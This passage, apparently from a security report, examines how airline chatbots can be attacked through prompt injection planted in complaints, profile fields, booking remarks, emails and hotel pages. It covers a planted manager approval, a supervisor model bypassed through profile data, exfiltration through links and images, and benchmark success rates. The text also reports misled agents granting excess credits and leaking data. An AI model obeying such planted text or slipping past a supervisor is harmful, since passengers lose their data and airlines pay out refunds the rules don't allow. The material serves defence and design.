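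### Exchanging one token for a narrower one

OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in with" buttons, lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. An airline could use RFC 8693, an OAuth extension published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2020, which describes how a program can exchange one token for another.

1. The passenger signs in, and the airline's authorisation server issues a token that names her.
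2. When the chatbot needs a booking, the chat server sends this token back to the authorisation server with proof of its own identity. It requests a new token for the reservation system only, with permission to read bookings and change seats.
3. The authorisation server checks that the chatbot may do this for passengers, and issues a token that expires within minutes.
4. The chat server attaches the new token to the tool call. The reservation system checks the token's signature, expiry, intended recipient and permissions, and then whether this passenger may use this booking.

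RFC 8693 allows a chatbot to act for a passenger by impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the new token names only the passenger, so the reservation system cannot distinguish the chatbot's actions from hers. Under delegation, the token also names the chatbot as acting for her. Delegation suits airlines better because staff investigating a disputed cancellation can see that it came through the chat. Delegation would also supply part of the access record that was missing in 2016, provided the airline records when bookings are viewed as well as when they are changed.

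The standard defines the exchange but leaves the policy to the operator, so an authorisation server could give the chatbot a broad token that lasts all day and still comply. Anyone who holds this kind of token can normally use it, so the operator should keep it on the server and out of the text the model reads. Attackers have stolen tokens from a chatbot supplier before, which is another reason to keep token lifetimes short.

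Airlines that connect their model through MCP get some of these rules from the standard. MCP's authorisation specification builds on OAuth, but implementing it is optional. A server that follows the specification must reject any token issued for a different service. It also may not forward the token it received to the system behind it, and needs a separate one for that system, which it can get through token exchange, for example. MCP doesn't define bookings, so the airline still has to write the check that determines whether a passenger may open a particular booking.

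### Extra proof for refunds and contact changes

A login from the same morning is enough for the chatbot to give a departure time, but it is weak evidence that the passenger is the one requesting a refund. Someone else may now have the phone, or a script like the one that ran in the business bank's chat may be sending the requests.

The El Al case shows why contact details need as much protection as money. Many later checks rely on a code or confirmation sent to the address in the booking, so a thief who replaces that address first will pass all of them. An airline should verify a change through the old address or a fresh login and notify both addresses. It could also block refunds for a day or so after a change. Sending refunds only to the original payment method removes much of the incentive, although vouchers and miles have no original card to return to.

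The extra check has to run outside the model, because it adds no protection if the server relies on the model's output to confirm that the passenger agreed. Ordinary software should display the amount, the destination and the booking on a separate screen, and the server should wait for the passenger's approval before it runs the function.

Bot Mutiny's *United Bans AI Agents; OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes an OpenAI payment feature in which the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint. The payment network issues a token for that purchase, so the agent never receives the card details. An airline could apply the same pattern to refunds.

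Every extra check will also stop some honest passengers. Someone who booked with an old work email address, or whose phone has died at the airport, cannot receive a verification code. Airlines need to let these passengers verify their identity with staff instead, and thieves will try to use that option too.

### Group bookings, travel agents and relatives

So far "the passenger's rights" has meant one person with their own bookings. Airline records are messier than that.

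A group booking can hold several people in one record. Each has some right to the booking, but not necessarily to see the others' passport numbers or cancel everyone's flights. If the airline checks only the record, all of them pass, including a former partner who is still on a shared holiday booking. The airline needs rules for each passenger and each action. One sensible arrangement would let travellers view the flights and change their own seats, but let only the person who paid cancel the whole booking. Delta's assistant can cancel only whole itineraries, so it matters a good deal there who may request a cancellation.

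Travel agents have authority over bookings they made for other people. With the shared logins that Nohl and Nikodijevic described, the reservation system could identify the agency but probably not the employee. A chatbot that accepts a claim to be "calling from the agency" would be worse. Agents should sign in as named employees, and their tokens should cover only their own agency's bookings. The contact details in the record may also be the agency's, in which case a one-time code goes to the agent and a traveller stranded at midnight cannot use it.

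Relatives are a harder case because the present arrangement works for them. A daughter can manage her father's trip with his surname and booking reference, and nobody has to set anything up. If the airline replaces that with a proper login and offers no alternative, he will probably give her his password, which would also give her access to his miles and stored cards. It would be better to let him invite her to one booking and withdraw the invitation whenever he likes. She could check him in and change seats but not collect a refund. Small children and passengers who cannot use the app need someone else to set this up, which again requires a human check.

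### United's ban on customers' own AI agents

Some passengers now give their passwords to software. Personal AI agents such as OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse can shop for users, and they need the customer's personal and payment details to book a flight, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026).

On November 11, 2026, United banned unauthorised AI agents on its own platforms and through travel agencies and price-comparison sites. Vasile (2026), in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, calls it the first such move by a US airline. United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) argues that shared logins can expose sensitive information and that agents may make purchases or account changes the customer didn't intend. The airline also cites federal rules that require a human to acknowledge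 at check-in that the bags contain no prohibited substances such as explosives.

Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, quotes the definition of an AI agent in United's contract, which includes AI-enabled browsers and applies even when the passenger approves each action. United can cancel bookings made with such agents without notice, according to Corry (2026), in *United Airlines bans third-party AI bots from booking flights*. Corry also reports that travellers may still use AI to search for and compare flights, although the contract's definition covers searching.

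United's point about passwords is sound. An agent with the customer's login has all of the customer's rights for as long as the password lasts, and the airline cannot tell which of the two made a change. The check-in argument only supports keeping a person at one step, which an agent could hand back to the passenger, and it has little bearing on who books the ticket. It applies equally to an airline's own chatbot, because if the model can fill in the baggage declaration as a parameter of a check-in function, no person has acknowledged the declaration.

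Security may not be United's only motive for banning AI agents from booking flights. In Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026), the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt says that United does not want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers, and wants to avoid the cost of a surge in automated flight searches. A ban on agents that act under supervision fits that explanation better than it fits the worry about unintended purchases.

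Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity-verification company Trua, told Smalley that blocking agents "just delays the inevitable", and he recommended verified identity tokens. His company stands to gain from that advice, but the technical case for it is good. Smalley reports that banks and airlines find it increasingly hard to tell customers from their AI assistants, so a ban may mainly catch the agents that identify themselves. A delegated token would let an airline recognise the agent, limit it to one booking and revoke its access without changing the customer's password. United has left room for this by prohibiting "unauthorized" agents and promising to keep evaluating the technology.

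Other airlines differ from United less than the headlines might suggest. Southwest's ChatGPT plug-in lets customers look up times and fares and compare trips (Vasile, 2026, *Southwest Adds ChatGPT Plug-In*), and none of that requires access to anyone's account. Delta says it has no partnership allowing outside agents to book directly on its platforms, according to Cross. None of the three airlines appears to give an outside agent a limited token for a customer's booking.

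Until airlines offer one, some customers will presumably keep sharing passwords, and their software agents may type into the airline's own chatbot. To the chat server, such an agent would look like an ordinary signed-in passenger. But a confirmation that requires a fingerprint on the passenger's phone would still reach a person, whichever program wrote the messages.

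## Instructions hidden in complaints, profiles and web pages

When a passenger signs in, the airline learns whose session it is, but not who wrote the text the model will read. A travel agency may have added a remark to the booking, and a suggested hotel's page may contain reviews by strangers. Any such text can carry an indirect prompt injection. A delegated token doesn't protect the passenger's own booking from the injection, because the resulting request comes from a genuine session.

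### Who can write to the chatbot's sources

An airline chatbot could pick up planted text from at least six sources. Airlines connect these sources differently, and a chatbot can take the actions in the last column only if it has a function for them.

| Source | Who can write to it | When the model reads it | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint text and attachments | Anyone who can open the claim form, and whoever wrote the attached documents | When it summarises or assesses the claim | A voucher or refund that the rules don't allow |
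| Name and profile fields | The account holder, or a thief with the login | At the start of a chat, or when it looks up the profile | Disclosure of the system prompt; treatment as a higher-status member |
| Booking remarks | Airline staff, travel agencies and, through special requests, passengers | When it retrieves the booking record | A cancellation, seat change or waived fee |
| Emails | Anyone who knows the address | When it sorts the inbox or drafts a reply | A reply containing someone else's data; a changed contact address |
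| Help pages | Airline staff and contractors, plus customers if the search covers a forum | When it looks up a rule | Wrong advice or a bad link for everyone who asks |
| Hotel and destination sites | Hotels, advertisers and reviewers | When it helps to plan a trip | A payment outside the airline's site; travel plans sent to a stranger |

The complaint form is probably the easiest place to hide instructions, because the airline invites free text from the public and has to read it. A help page is much harder to alter, but an altered page would reach every passenger who asks the chatbot about the rule it explains. Reservation systems usually accept only plain letters in a name and limit its length, which leaves little room for instructions. Loyalty profiles may have fields with fewer restrictions.

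Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* names web pages and downloaded documents as common sources of planted instructions. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of simulated attacks on AI agents, describes a case in which text inside an image led an agent to send saved wifi passwords to the attacker. A passenger's photo of a damaged suitcase could contain planted instructions too.

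### How a complaint becomes a refund

Suppose a passenger claims compensation for a delay too short to qualify. The passenger attaches a document that includes a fake internal note in which a manager approves an exceptional payment.

1. The claim form stores the complaint and the attachment as the passenger's own statements.
2. The server places both in the model's input, after the airline's instruction to summarise the case for a refund decision.
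3. The model writes the summary. A sound summary would report that the passenger's document contains a supposed approval. A misled model writes that a manager has approved the payment.
4. A second model, or an employee, reads the summary and finds an approval there, with no sign that the passenger wrote it.
5. The refund function runs with valid arguments.

In step 3, the model should only report the passenger's passage, but it treats the passage as a decision it has to carry forward. By step 4, the reader can find the mistake only by opening the original document.

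Chen and colleagues tested something similar in a simulated customer-service system. A customer asked about a late order and requested a small courtesy credit. The guidelines, which the agent could look up, capped such credits at $100 per incident. The attacker had planted a fake approval from a manager in the case notes and in a note field on the order, the test's nearest equivalent to a booking remark. An agent using Google's Gemini 3 Pro read both notes, granted $325 and cited the approval in its reply, while one using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the cap.

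The planted case note appeared to come from the back office. Passengers can't normally write case notes, so the attacker in this test has more access than a complaint form would give. But passengers would have much the same access if an airline let a model copy parts of their complaints into the notes.

How the airline phrases the task also matters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the agent under test, compared requests by how much they left open. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and deferred to whatever the content said than when the user named the action, even if the agent still had to find details such as an amount in the content. "Read this complaint and resolve it" is therefore riskier than a request to extract only the flight number and the length of the claimed delay, which leaves planted text far less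 to influence.

### A supervisor that read only the chat

Some operators add a second model to supervise the chatbot. *Bypassing LLM Supervisor Agents Through Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security firm Praetorian on April 10, 2026, describes how the firm's testers got past such a supervisor in a customer-service product. Praetorian doesn't name the product or link it to an airline.

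One model in the product answered customers, while a supervisor checked the chat for attempts at manipulation. The supervisor consistently blocked the attempts that testers typed into the chat. The testers then put instructions in profile fields of their own account, such as the name, and had the chat model retrieve the profile. The model followed the instructions, and the supervisor did not flag them because it inspected only what came through the chat window.

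Praetorian explains that in many such products, the supervisor approves the message before the server adds the profile, so it never checks the full text that the chat model receives. Eurostar's filter had a related gap because it checked only the latest message.

Praetorian doesn't report how often the attack worked or what it gave the testers. The testers attacked from their own account, which limits the harm if the chatbot can reach only that account. The same profile field would be more dangerous if the chatbot used a service account, or if a staff assistant later read it.

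Praetorian says its testers regularly get past supervisors through profile data, stored documents and even email subject lines. It recommends that the supervisor inspect the complete assembled text, that operators treat every user-editable field as untrusted, and that a further check cover the model's reply. Praetorian sells this kind of testing, but an airline can check its own exposure by listing every field that enters the model's input and noting who can edit it.

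### Attack success rates in travel and customer service

Two benchmarks give a rough idea of how often planted text works when nobody has added a defence. Neither tests a real airline's chatbot.

*AgentDojo* (2024) gives an agent simulated tools and ordinary tasks in four settings. Its travel suite covers finding and reserving flights, restaurants and rental cars, so the agent works for a traveller, much like a trip-planning chatbot, rather than inside an airline's back office. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases across the four settings, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025).

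The benchmark places the attacker's text where outside content would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated environment to see whether, for example, money moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this avoids relying on another model to judge success.

In results from October 2026, attack success rates against undefended agents vary considerably. *Kairos* (2026) reports rates of 21.4% for GPT-4.1 and 15.0% for Qwen3.6-35B in its travel suite. A third agent, which completed fewer than a third of its ordinary tasks across the benchmark, had a rate of 35.7%. In *GRAD* (2026), none of 20 travel attacks succeeded against DeepSeek Flash, although the planted text reached the model every time. Twenty runs are too few to show that the model is immune. If the true success rate were 10%, about one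 such test in eight would still produce no successes.

Newer models can resist the benchmark's stock attacks and still not complete the user's task. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran 20 cases from the banking suite on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and no attack succeeded. Both models completed every task when there was no attack, but under attack Gemini 3 Flash completed 60% of the users' tasks and Fable 5 completed none. An attacker who can't trick an airline's chatbot into giving a refund might therefore still be able to stop it from helping other passengers.

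DTap is broader and harder, and its 14 domains include imitations of Booking.com, Expedia, United Airlines and Southwest Airlines. In its 120 indirect travel cases, the attacker's goals include sending the traveller's details to a hotel, directing payment outside the platform, and completing a transaction when the user was only browsing. In customer service, they include obtaining other customers' data, getting excessive refunds and causing mass cancellations.

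The table shows the success rates of indirect attacks. Each row lists the model and the agent software that ran it, which controls how the model's tool calls are carried out.

| Model and agent software | Travel | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro in Google ADK | 84.2% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.2 in OpenAI Agents SDK | 66.7% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenAI Agents SDK | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B in OpenAI Agents SDK | 40.8% | 21.4% |
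| GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw | 32.5% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 11.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.0% | 2.9% |

Chen and colleagues developed the attacks against GPT-5.1, kept ones that succeeded, and replayed them against the other models. The table mainly shows how well these proven attacks work on other models, so its rates are not the chance that a casual attempt will succeed.

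Many of the attacks also tampered with the descriptions of the agent's tools, which a dishonest or compromised tool supplier could do but a passenger filing a complaint could not. In customer service, planted data alone succeeded in 24.1% of cases on average, compared with 42.2% when the attacker also altered tool descriptions. The lower figure is more relevant to complaints and profiles.

An agent could resist hidden instructions and still be useful. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.4% of the ordinary travel tasks, compared with 99.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Changing the surrounding software had inconsistent effects. Moving GPT-5.2 to OpenClaw halved its rate in travel but hardly changed it in customer service.

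### How data leaves the chat

An attacker who tricks a model into disclosing data still needs a way to receive it. If the attacker planted text in a hotel review, the chatbot's reply goes to the passenger who asked about the hotel, so the data has to reach the attacker by some other route.

Links can leak passenger data. A web address can contain extra text after the site's name, and the site's owner can read that text in the server's logs. If a model writes a link whose address includes the passenger's surname and booking reference, clicking it sends both to the site's owner. Some messaging services fetch a preview of each link, so the data may leak without a click.

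Images are riskier than links because a browser normally loads them as soon as the reply appears. The request for the image carries whatever the model put in its address, and the passenger may not notice anything odd. An airline can prevent most of this by displaying only links and images that point to a short list of its own sites. The content security policy that limits where scripts load from can also limit where images load from.

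Outgoing email is a more direct way to leak data if the model can choose the recipient. In one DTap case, the attacker planted a forged email thread that implied the user had approved a disclosure. The agent inferred consent, retrieved confidential customer data and sent it out. The server should instead take the recipient's address from the booking. The extra checks on changes to contact details then also protect these emails.

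Leaks through messages and notes to other systems are easier to overlook. DTap's travel cases include attempts to make the agent pass personal details to hotels or other third parties. These attempts succeeded in all 15 cases with Gemini 3 Pro and in 8 of 15 with GPT-5.4. An airline assistant that sends special requests to a hotel could leak personal details in a similar way.

Notes can also pass instructions to an agent that reads them later. In another DTap case, several entries that looked harmless on their own led an agent to replace the user's emergency contact and then pay a deposit to the new contact. A complaint summary could affect an airline's systems in the same way if a second model reads and acts on it.

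Data can also leak without an attacker. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety institutes of South Korea and Singapore, tested agents for leaks in 12 ordinary tasks in areas including customer support. Limiting who can receive data and what enters the model's input reduces both accidental and deliberate leaks.

### What filters and training can achieve

A content filter can check a complaint or web page before the model reads it, and some filters work well against known attacks. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built attacks on a system of cooperating agents in Amazon's Bedrock service. The attacks revealed the agents' instructions and ran tools with inputs the attacker chose, but Bedrock's built-in filter stopped them when the researchers turned it on.

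Filters can also block legitimate work. In *CT0* (2026), one filter cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the agent then completed only 13 of 32 ordinary tasks, down from 23. With another version of the filter, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. Complaints are likely to be hard for any filter, because honest passengers also make demands, quote staff and insist that someone has already approved their refund.

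Published filters have failed against attacks adapted to get past them. One filter stopped every standard attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% succeeded after Ma and colleagues adapted them.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised against expecting a complete fix for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that filters, training and markers around untrusted text can lower the risk but not remove it, because an LLM has no built-in boundary between data and instructions. He is particularly wary of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly, and of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

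He describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be repaired by making it use the right person's authority for each file, but there is no equivalent repair for an LLM, because any text it reads may change the requests it makes.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. About 3% succeeded, producing more than 60,000 policy violations. The organisers then built a benchmark from the results, and its attacks had a success rate of nearly 100% across all the agents they tested. A few attacks can therefore work on almost every agent even when the average success rate is low.

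Model training has improved considerably since then. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which are typed messages, but 3.77% of its indirect attacks, which use planted text. The indirect attacks were therefore roughly 75 times as likely to work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, a failure rate of 0.21%.

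Anthropic's models show a similar trend. According to Anthropic, an internal attacker succeeded against a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attempts without added safeguards and 1.4% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts.

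These results make the choice of model an important security decision, but they don't justify relying on the model alone to protect refunds. At a 0.21% success rate per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 independent tries, and a public complaint form may accept that many. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train and to test its models, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

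An airline may also run a cheaper or older model than the ones in these announcements. After another public competition, NIST, the US standards agency, reported that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. An attacker could therefore develop an attack against a robust public model and try it on the airline's weaker one.

David C recommends putting most of the effort into ordinary code that limits what the system can do. He cites the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A chatbot that has read a stranger's hotel review should be unable to open the passenger's booking or issue a refund, even if the passenger could do both. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. He suggests that if an airline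 can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit an LLM.

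## How system architecture widens or narrows the damage

Filters and training don't remove prompt injection entirely, so an airline should plan for someone eventually taking full control of the model. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested typed attacks across ten customer-service scenarios and found that airline support was the easiest to compromise. The damage then depends on which data and functions the airline lets the model access.

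### Five arrangements compared

The table assumes that the server stores the conversation and cleans the model's output, so a manipulated model cannot run scripts in anyone's browser.

| Arrangement | What it can do for passengers | Worst result if the model is fully misled |
|---|---|---|
| Help-page bot with no account access | Explain baggage, fare and check-in rules; link to the right page | Wrong advice or a link to a fake payment page, possibly for everyone who asks |
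| Read-only bot after login | Also show bookings, flight status, miles and the progress of a refund | Disclosure of the passenger's own records, or of many passengers' records if the bot uses a service account |
| Model that only selects from fixed actions | Start a listed action, such as sending a boarding pass to the address on file | The wrong action from the list |
| One agent holding every tool | Rebook, cancel, refund, issue vouchers and send emails in one conversation | Any combination of these, plus disclosure of whatever the agent can read |
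| Several agents with separate tool servers | The same services, divided among specialised agents | Misuse of one agent's tools if the separation holds; otherwise the same as for one agent |

Korean Air's LLM chatbot answers questions about rules and links to pages, so it belongs in the first row. Airlines whose chatbots complete transactions rarely disclose enough to show which of the last three rows applies.

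In the third row, the damage depends heavily on the action list. If the list includes "cancel my booking" and the server runs that action without confirmation, a misled model can cancel a trip. If it includes only "open the cancellation page", the passenger still has to cancel the booking.

### Counting paths from untrusted text to sensitive actions

A simple count helps to compare designs. For each model in the system, multiply the number of untrusted sources it reads by the number of sensitive actions it can trigger, then add up the results:

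exposure = Σ (untrusted sources × sensitive actions)

Suppose one agent reads complaint attachments, booking remarks, emails and hotel pages. It has six write tools, which can change a flight, cancel a flight, change a seat, replace contact details, issue a refund and issue a voucher. Text in any of the four sources could trigger any of the six tools, which gives 4 × 6 = 24 paths. Connecting a fifth source would add six more, even if the airline used it only for restaurant recommendations.

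The table recounts the paths after different ways of splitting the work.

| Design | Calculation | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reads and acts | 4 × 6 | 24 |
| One agent reads two sources and has the refund and voucher tools; another reads the other two and has the remaining four tools | (2 × 2) + (2 × 4) | 12 |
| A reader has no write tools, and an actor sees nothing from the four sources | (4 × 0) + (0 × 6) | 0 |
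| The reader sends the actor free-text summaries | 4 × 6 | 24 |
| The reader sends only fixed fields from complaints, which only the refund and voucher tools use | 1 × 2 | 2 |

Separating the component that reads text from the one that takes actions removes all 24 attack paths, but the second component then can't use anything the first one reads. Passing free-text summaries between them makes the system useful again but restores every path, because a summary can carry a planted instruction. Passing only fixed fields is a compromise. If those fields are a flight number and the length of the claimed delay, someone filing a dishonest complaint can exaggerate the delay but can't use the complaint to request a cancellation.

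The passenger's message is also an untrusted source when the passenger is the attacker. It adds six paths to the single agent, for a total of 30. Separating the reader from the actor doesn't remove these six paths, because the actor still has to read the passenger's request. Delegated tokens can limit them to the passenger's own bookings, and a policy gate can block payments that the fare rules don't allow.

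A count of sensitive actions gives a seat change and a refund the same weight, so an airline should also look at which paths lead to money or contact details. The count should include displaying outside links and sending emails, because a read-only bot can leak booking details through them and would otherwise score zero.

### Four patterns that suit an airline

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably meet this standard. Their six patterns therefore give up some flexibility, and four of them fit an airline's work particularly well.

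With an action selector, the model picks an action from a fixed list based on the passenger's message and never receives what the action returns, so text planted in a booking record can't mislead it. But the chatbot can't handle a request for "the cheapest flight tomorrow that arrives before noon", because the model would need the flight results to choose one. It will also turn away reasonable requests that the developers didn't think to list.

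Plan-then-execute lets the model use several tools, as long as it chooses all the calls before it reads any outside text. "Email my itinerary to my sister at this address" becomes one call to read the booking and another to send the email. An attacker who planted instructions in a booking remark could change the wording of the email but could not add a call to cancel the booking. A fixed list of calls won't help a passenger who writes "my connection is cancelled, get me home tonight", because the right next step might be another flight, a train or a hotel, depending on what the first search finds.

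The dual-model pattern divides the work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable. The privileged model can name that variable in a tool call, but it never receives the contents. This works for a request to find the hotel's address in a confirmation email and send the hotel the arrival time, but not for "do whatever my travel agent's email says", because there the untrusted text has to determine the action.

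Context minimisation is the only one of the four designs aimed mainly at the passenger's own message. Suppose a passenger asks what a flight change costs and adds an argument for waiving the fee. The model turns the message into a fare query, and the server then deletes the message from the model's input. The model writes its reply from the query and the price, without the argument. The passenger can still influence which query the model makes. Deleting the message also removes details that an honest passenger would want considered, so the chatbot can't take account of a bereavement when it explains the fee, or tell what a follow-up such as "and the one after that?" refers to.

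Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their ideas to a booking assistant that makes reservations with outside businesses. In their example, a dishonest user asks for a restaurant reservation and for other customers' recorded allergies in the same request. A dishonest hotel might write a description that makes the assistant choose an expensive suite or put the guest's details in the comments field.

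A filter that only checks whether a message is about booking would let the allergy request through, because part of the request is about booking. Limiting the assistant to the user's own access protects other customers but doesn't address the hotel's description. The researchers would also keep free-text event descriptions out of the calendar data the assistant sees. An airline could similarly give its chatbot flight times and fares without the booking remarks, though the chatbot then couldn't answer questions about those remarks.

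For the hotel descriptions, the researchers recommend the dual-model pattern or a more elaborate version in which the model writes a program. The assistant plans the search from the user's request alone, and a model without tools rates how well each hotel fits. A hotel could still use its description to inflate its own rating, but rating each hotel in a separate model run, as the researchers suggest for product reviews, stops it from lowering its competitors' ratings. The researchers reasoned through these designs but did not measure attack success rates.

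### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known of the program-writing systems. Willison (2025), who had proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023, welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" against prompt injection.

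Suppose a passenger types "tell my hotel when I land", and the hotel's address is in a confirmation email. Following the account of CaMeL in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the system would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model sees the passenger's request and the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the booking, finds the hotel's address in the email and sends the arrival time.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The privileged model doesn't see the results.
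3. The interpreter gives the confirmation email to the quarantined model, which returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. The arrival time comes from the reservation system and is private to the passenger. The address comes from an outside email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against the airline's policy for outgoing email. The policy might forbid sending private data to an address taken from untrusted text, in which case the interpreter blocks the call.

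An instruction planted in an email can make the quarantined model return a wrong address, but nothing more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which a recipient's address extracted from an untrusted email keeps its "untrusted" label through to the policy check. The label matters because the address itself looks like any other.

In this example, a strict policy would also block the legitimate version of the request. An airline could ask the passenger to confirm the address, or take it from a verified list of hotels.

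CaMeL trusts the user's request, as Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. That makes sense for a personal assistant, whose owner has little reason to attack it, but it is a weakness for an airline. A passenger who wants an undeserved refund writes the text from which CaMeL makes its plan. The airline then depends on its policies, because separating the two models protects it only from third parties.

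False data can also send the program down a harmful branch that the plan already contains. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They showed that a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead a web-browsing agent to the attacker's site. An airline chatbot's plan might call for compensation if a flight was more than three hours late. If the program reads the length of the delay from the passenger's attachment, the passenger can trigger the payment by lying. The program should use the airline's own flight records instead.

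### Security and task success

CaMeL has done very well in security tests, but estimates of how many ordinary tasks it can complete vary widely. Tallam and Miller, citing earlier work, give 67% for the AgentDojo benchmark. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the benchmark's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL through an adapter, and their own competing defence completed 59 of the same 97 tasks.

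The type of task probably matters more than either figure. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life in which the agent must change its plan, for example when a website requires a login code. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four main models tested, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL either, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent never finished a task. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning.

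Airlines get many requests that a program can plan for in advance, such as choosing a seat or resending a receipt. Disruptions are harder to plan for, and passengers need help most during them. A detailed plan can include branches for common outcomes, but somebody still has to handle the ones it doesn't cover.

CaMeL also takes longer because it uses two models. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, estimate from published GPT-4 response times that reviewing ten emails could take over ten seconds. They suggest reusing safe plans for common requests. This should work well for an airline because many passengers ask for the same few things. Staff also need to keep a policy up to date for each tool.

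### Related systems and later improvements

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system meant to keep the labels while giving the planner more freedom. FIDES plans one step at a time and hides a result from the planner only if reading it would restrict what the agent may do next. A quarantined model can then read the hidden text and return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

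FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every planner tested, including FIDES, so hiding text from the planner was not enough to stop them.

Another approach, *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), asks the user to confirm only the tool calls that it can't clear using the labels. It stopped all targeted AgentDojo attacks and lost only about 2% of task success under attack. To ask fewer questions, it estimates which earlier text influenced each call, using either a second model or a measure of the model's attention. A wrong estimate could drop a label that should have blocked the call. Asking the user also doesn't protect the airline from a passenger who is trying to cheat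 it.

For agents that work through a screen, Foerster and colleagues had the planner write much longer programs with many fallback branches. Their agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An airline can largely avoid this loss by connecting its chatbot to well-defined functions instead of web pages.

Labelling can also start in the database. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) presents an early prototype that can withhold any row built from unchecked text. An airline could use such a rule to keep unchecked remarks out of the model's input for every application that queries the database. The published experiments measured the prototype's speed but did not test it against prompt injection.

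### When several agents are no safer than one

Splitting refunds, bookings and complaints among separate agents can seem to apply least privilege, but it reduces the number of attack paths only if the agents can't pass instructions to each other. An experiment shows that they can easily do so.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator assigned them work. The user wanted a summary of the applicants sent to a colleague, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

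The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary into the text of its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the orchestrator as its user, so its planner read the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added the outside email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with more than one agent and one untrusted source fails on some request, however well CaMeL protects each agent individually.

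*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a compliance agent that takes in a planted instruction and passes a tainted approval to the orchestrator. At an airline, the same could happen when a complaints agent writes to a refund agent. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models can follow a malicious request from another agent even if they resist the same request as a direct injection.

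The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the data never reaches the receiving planner. An orchestrator may write "send the attached text to the attached recipient", but the interpreter rejects the call if the instruction itself contains anything from a tool's output.

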